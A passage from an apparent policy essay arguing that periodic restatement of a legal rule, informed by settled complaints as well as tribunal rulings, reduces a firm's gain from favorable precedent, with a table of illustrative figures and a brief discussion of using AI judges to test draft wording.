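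Fixed dates would reduce what the firm could gain from a precedent. In the earlier arithmetic, the firm gained 100 from a favorable precedent. Suppose it receives that value as 10 a year for ten years, a trial costs each side 1, and the body resets the line regardless of who won the earlier cases. The table shows the position just after a restatement.

| Time until the next restatement | Firm's stake in a ruling | Claims that get a ruling | Firm's average gain from precedent, per claim | Most the firm will pay to settle a claim with a 0.7 chance |
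|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restatement | 100 | 39% | 16 | 48 |
| 5 years | 50 | 38% | 8 | 28 |
| 2 years | 20 | 35% | About 3 | 16 |
| 1 year | 10 | 30% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | None | 0 | 9 |

Restating the rule doesn't make the rulings fairer, since claimants still win only 25 to 30% of them, but each ruling matters for less time. If the body restates the rule too often, nobody finds a ruling worth the cost of a trial, and the tribunal produces no rulings for the body to review. In this example, restating the rule every two years removes about four-fifths of the firm's gain and only a tenth of the rulings.

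All of this depends on the body seeing the complaints that settled as well as the rulings. If it only wrote down what the tribunal had decided, it would make the firm's wins permanent, and a win just before a restatement would be especially valuable. Hoffman similarly wanted American employers to report their settlements, because nobody can judge a law's effect from published opinions alone.

For the pressure rule, the first written version might limit agents to two contacts a month, forbid false statements about the neighbours and require an agent to stop when asked. The general ban on undue pressure would still cover everything else, because otherwise the firm's agents could obey all three limits and pressure householders in some other way. Suppose they start contacting householders' employers. Some householders complain, the firm settles the strongest complaints, and the tribunal allows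 the conduct in one mild case. At the next restatement, the body reads the settled complaints along with that ruling and bans contacting employers.

Before publishing the ban, the body could use He and colleagues' method and have several AI judges apply the draft to a few hundred old complaints. It could then reword the draft wherever the judges disagreed, before the firm could exploit the gap. A person would have to check that the new wording still protected householders, because the judges would also agree on a rule that allowed everything.

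The firm would know the date of each restatement and could plan its lobbying around it. It would have less reason to spend heavily on any one restatement, because the next could reverse the result two years later, but its opponents would have to outargue it every time. A permanent advocate for householders, funded by a levy on the firms, could prepare for the same dates.

The tribunal would also have to stop using the rulings that the body had overridden. Widiss's work suggests that human courts find this hard. An AI judge trained on those rulings might have even more difficulty, because marking them as overridden would not remove what it had already learned from them.
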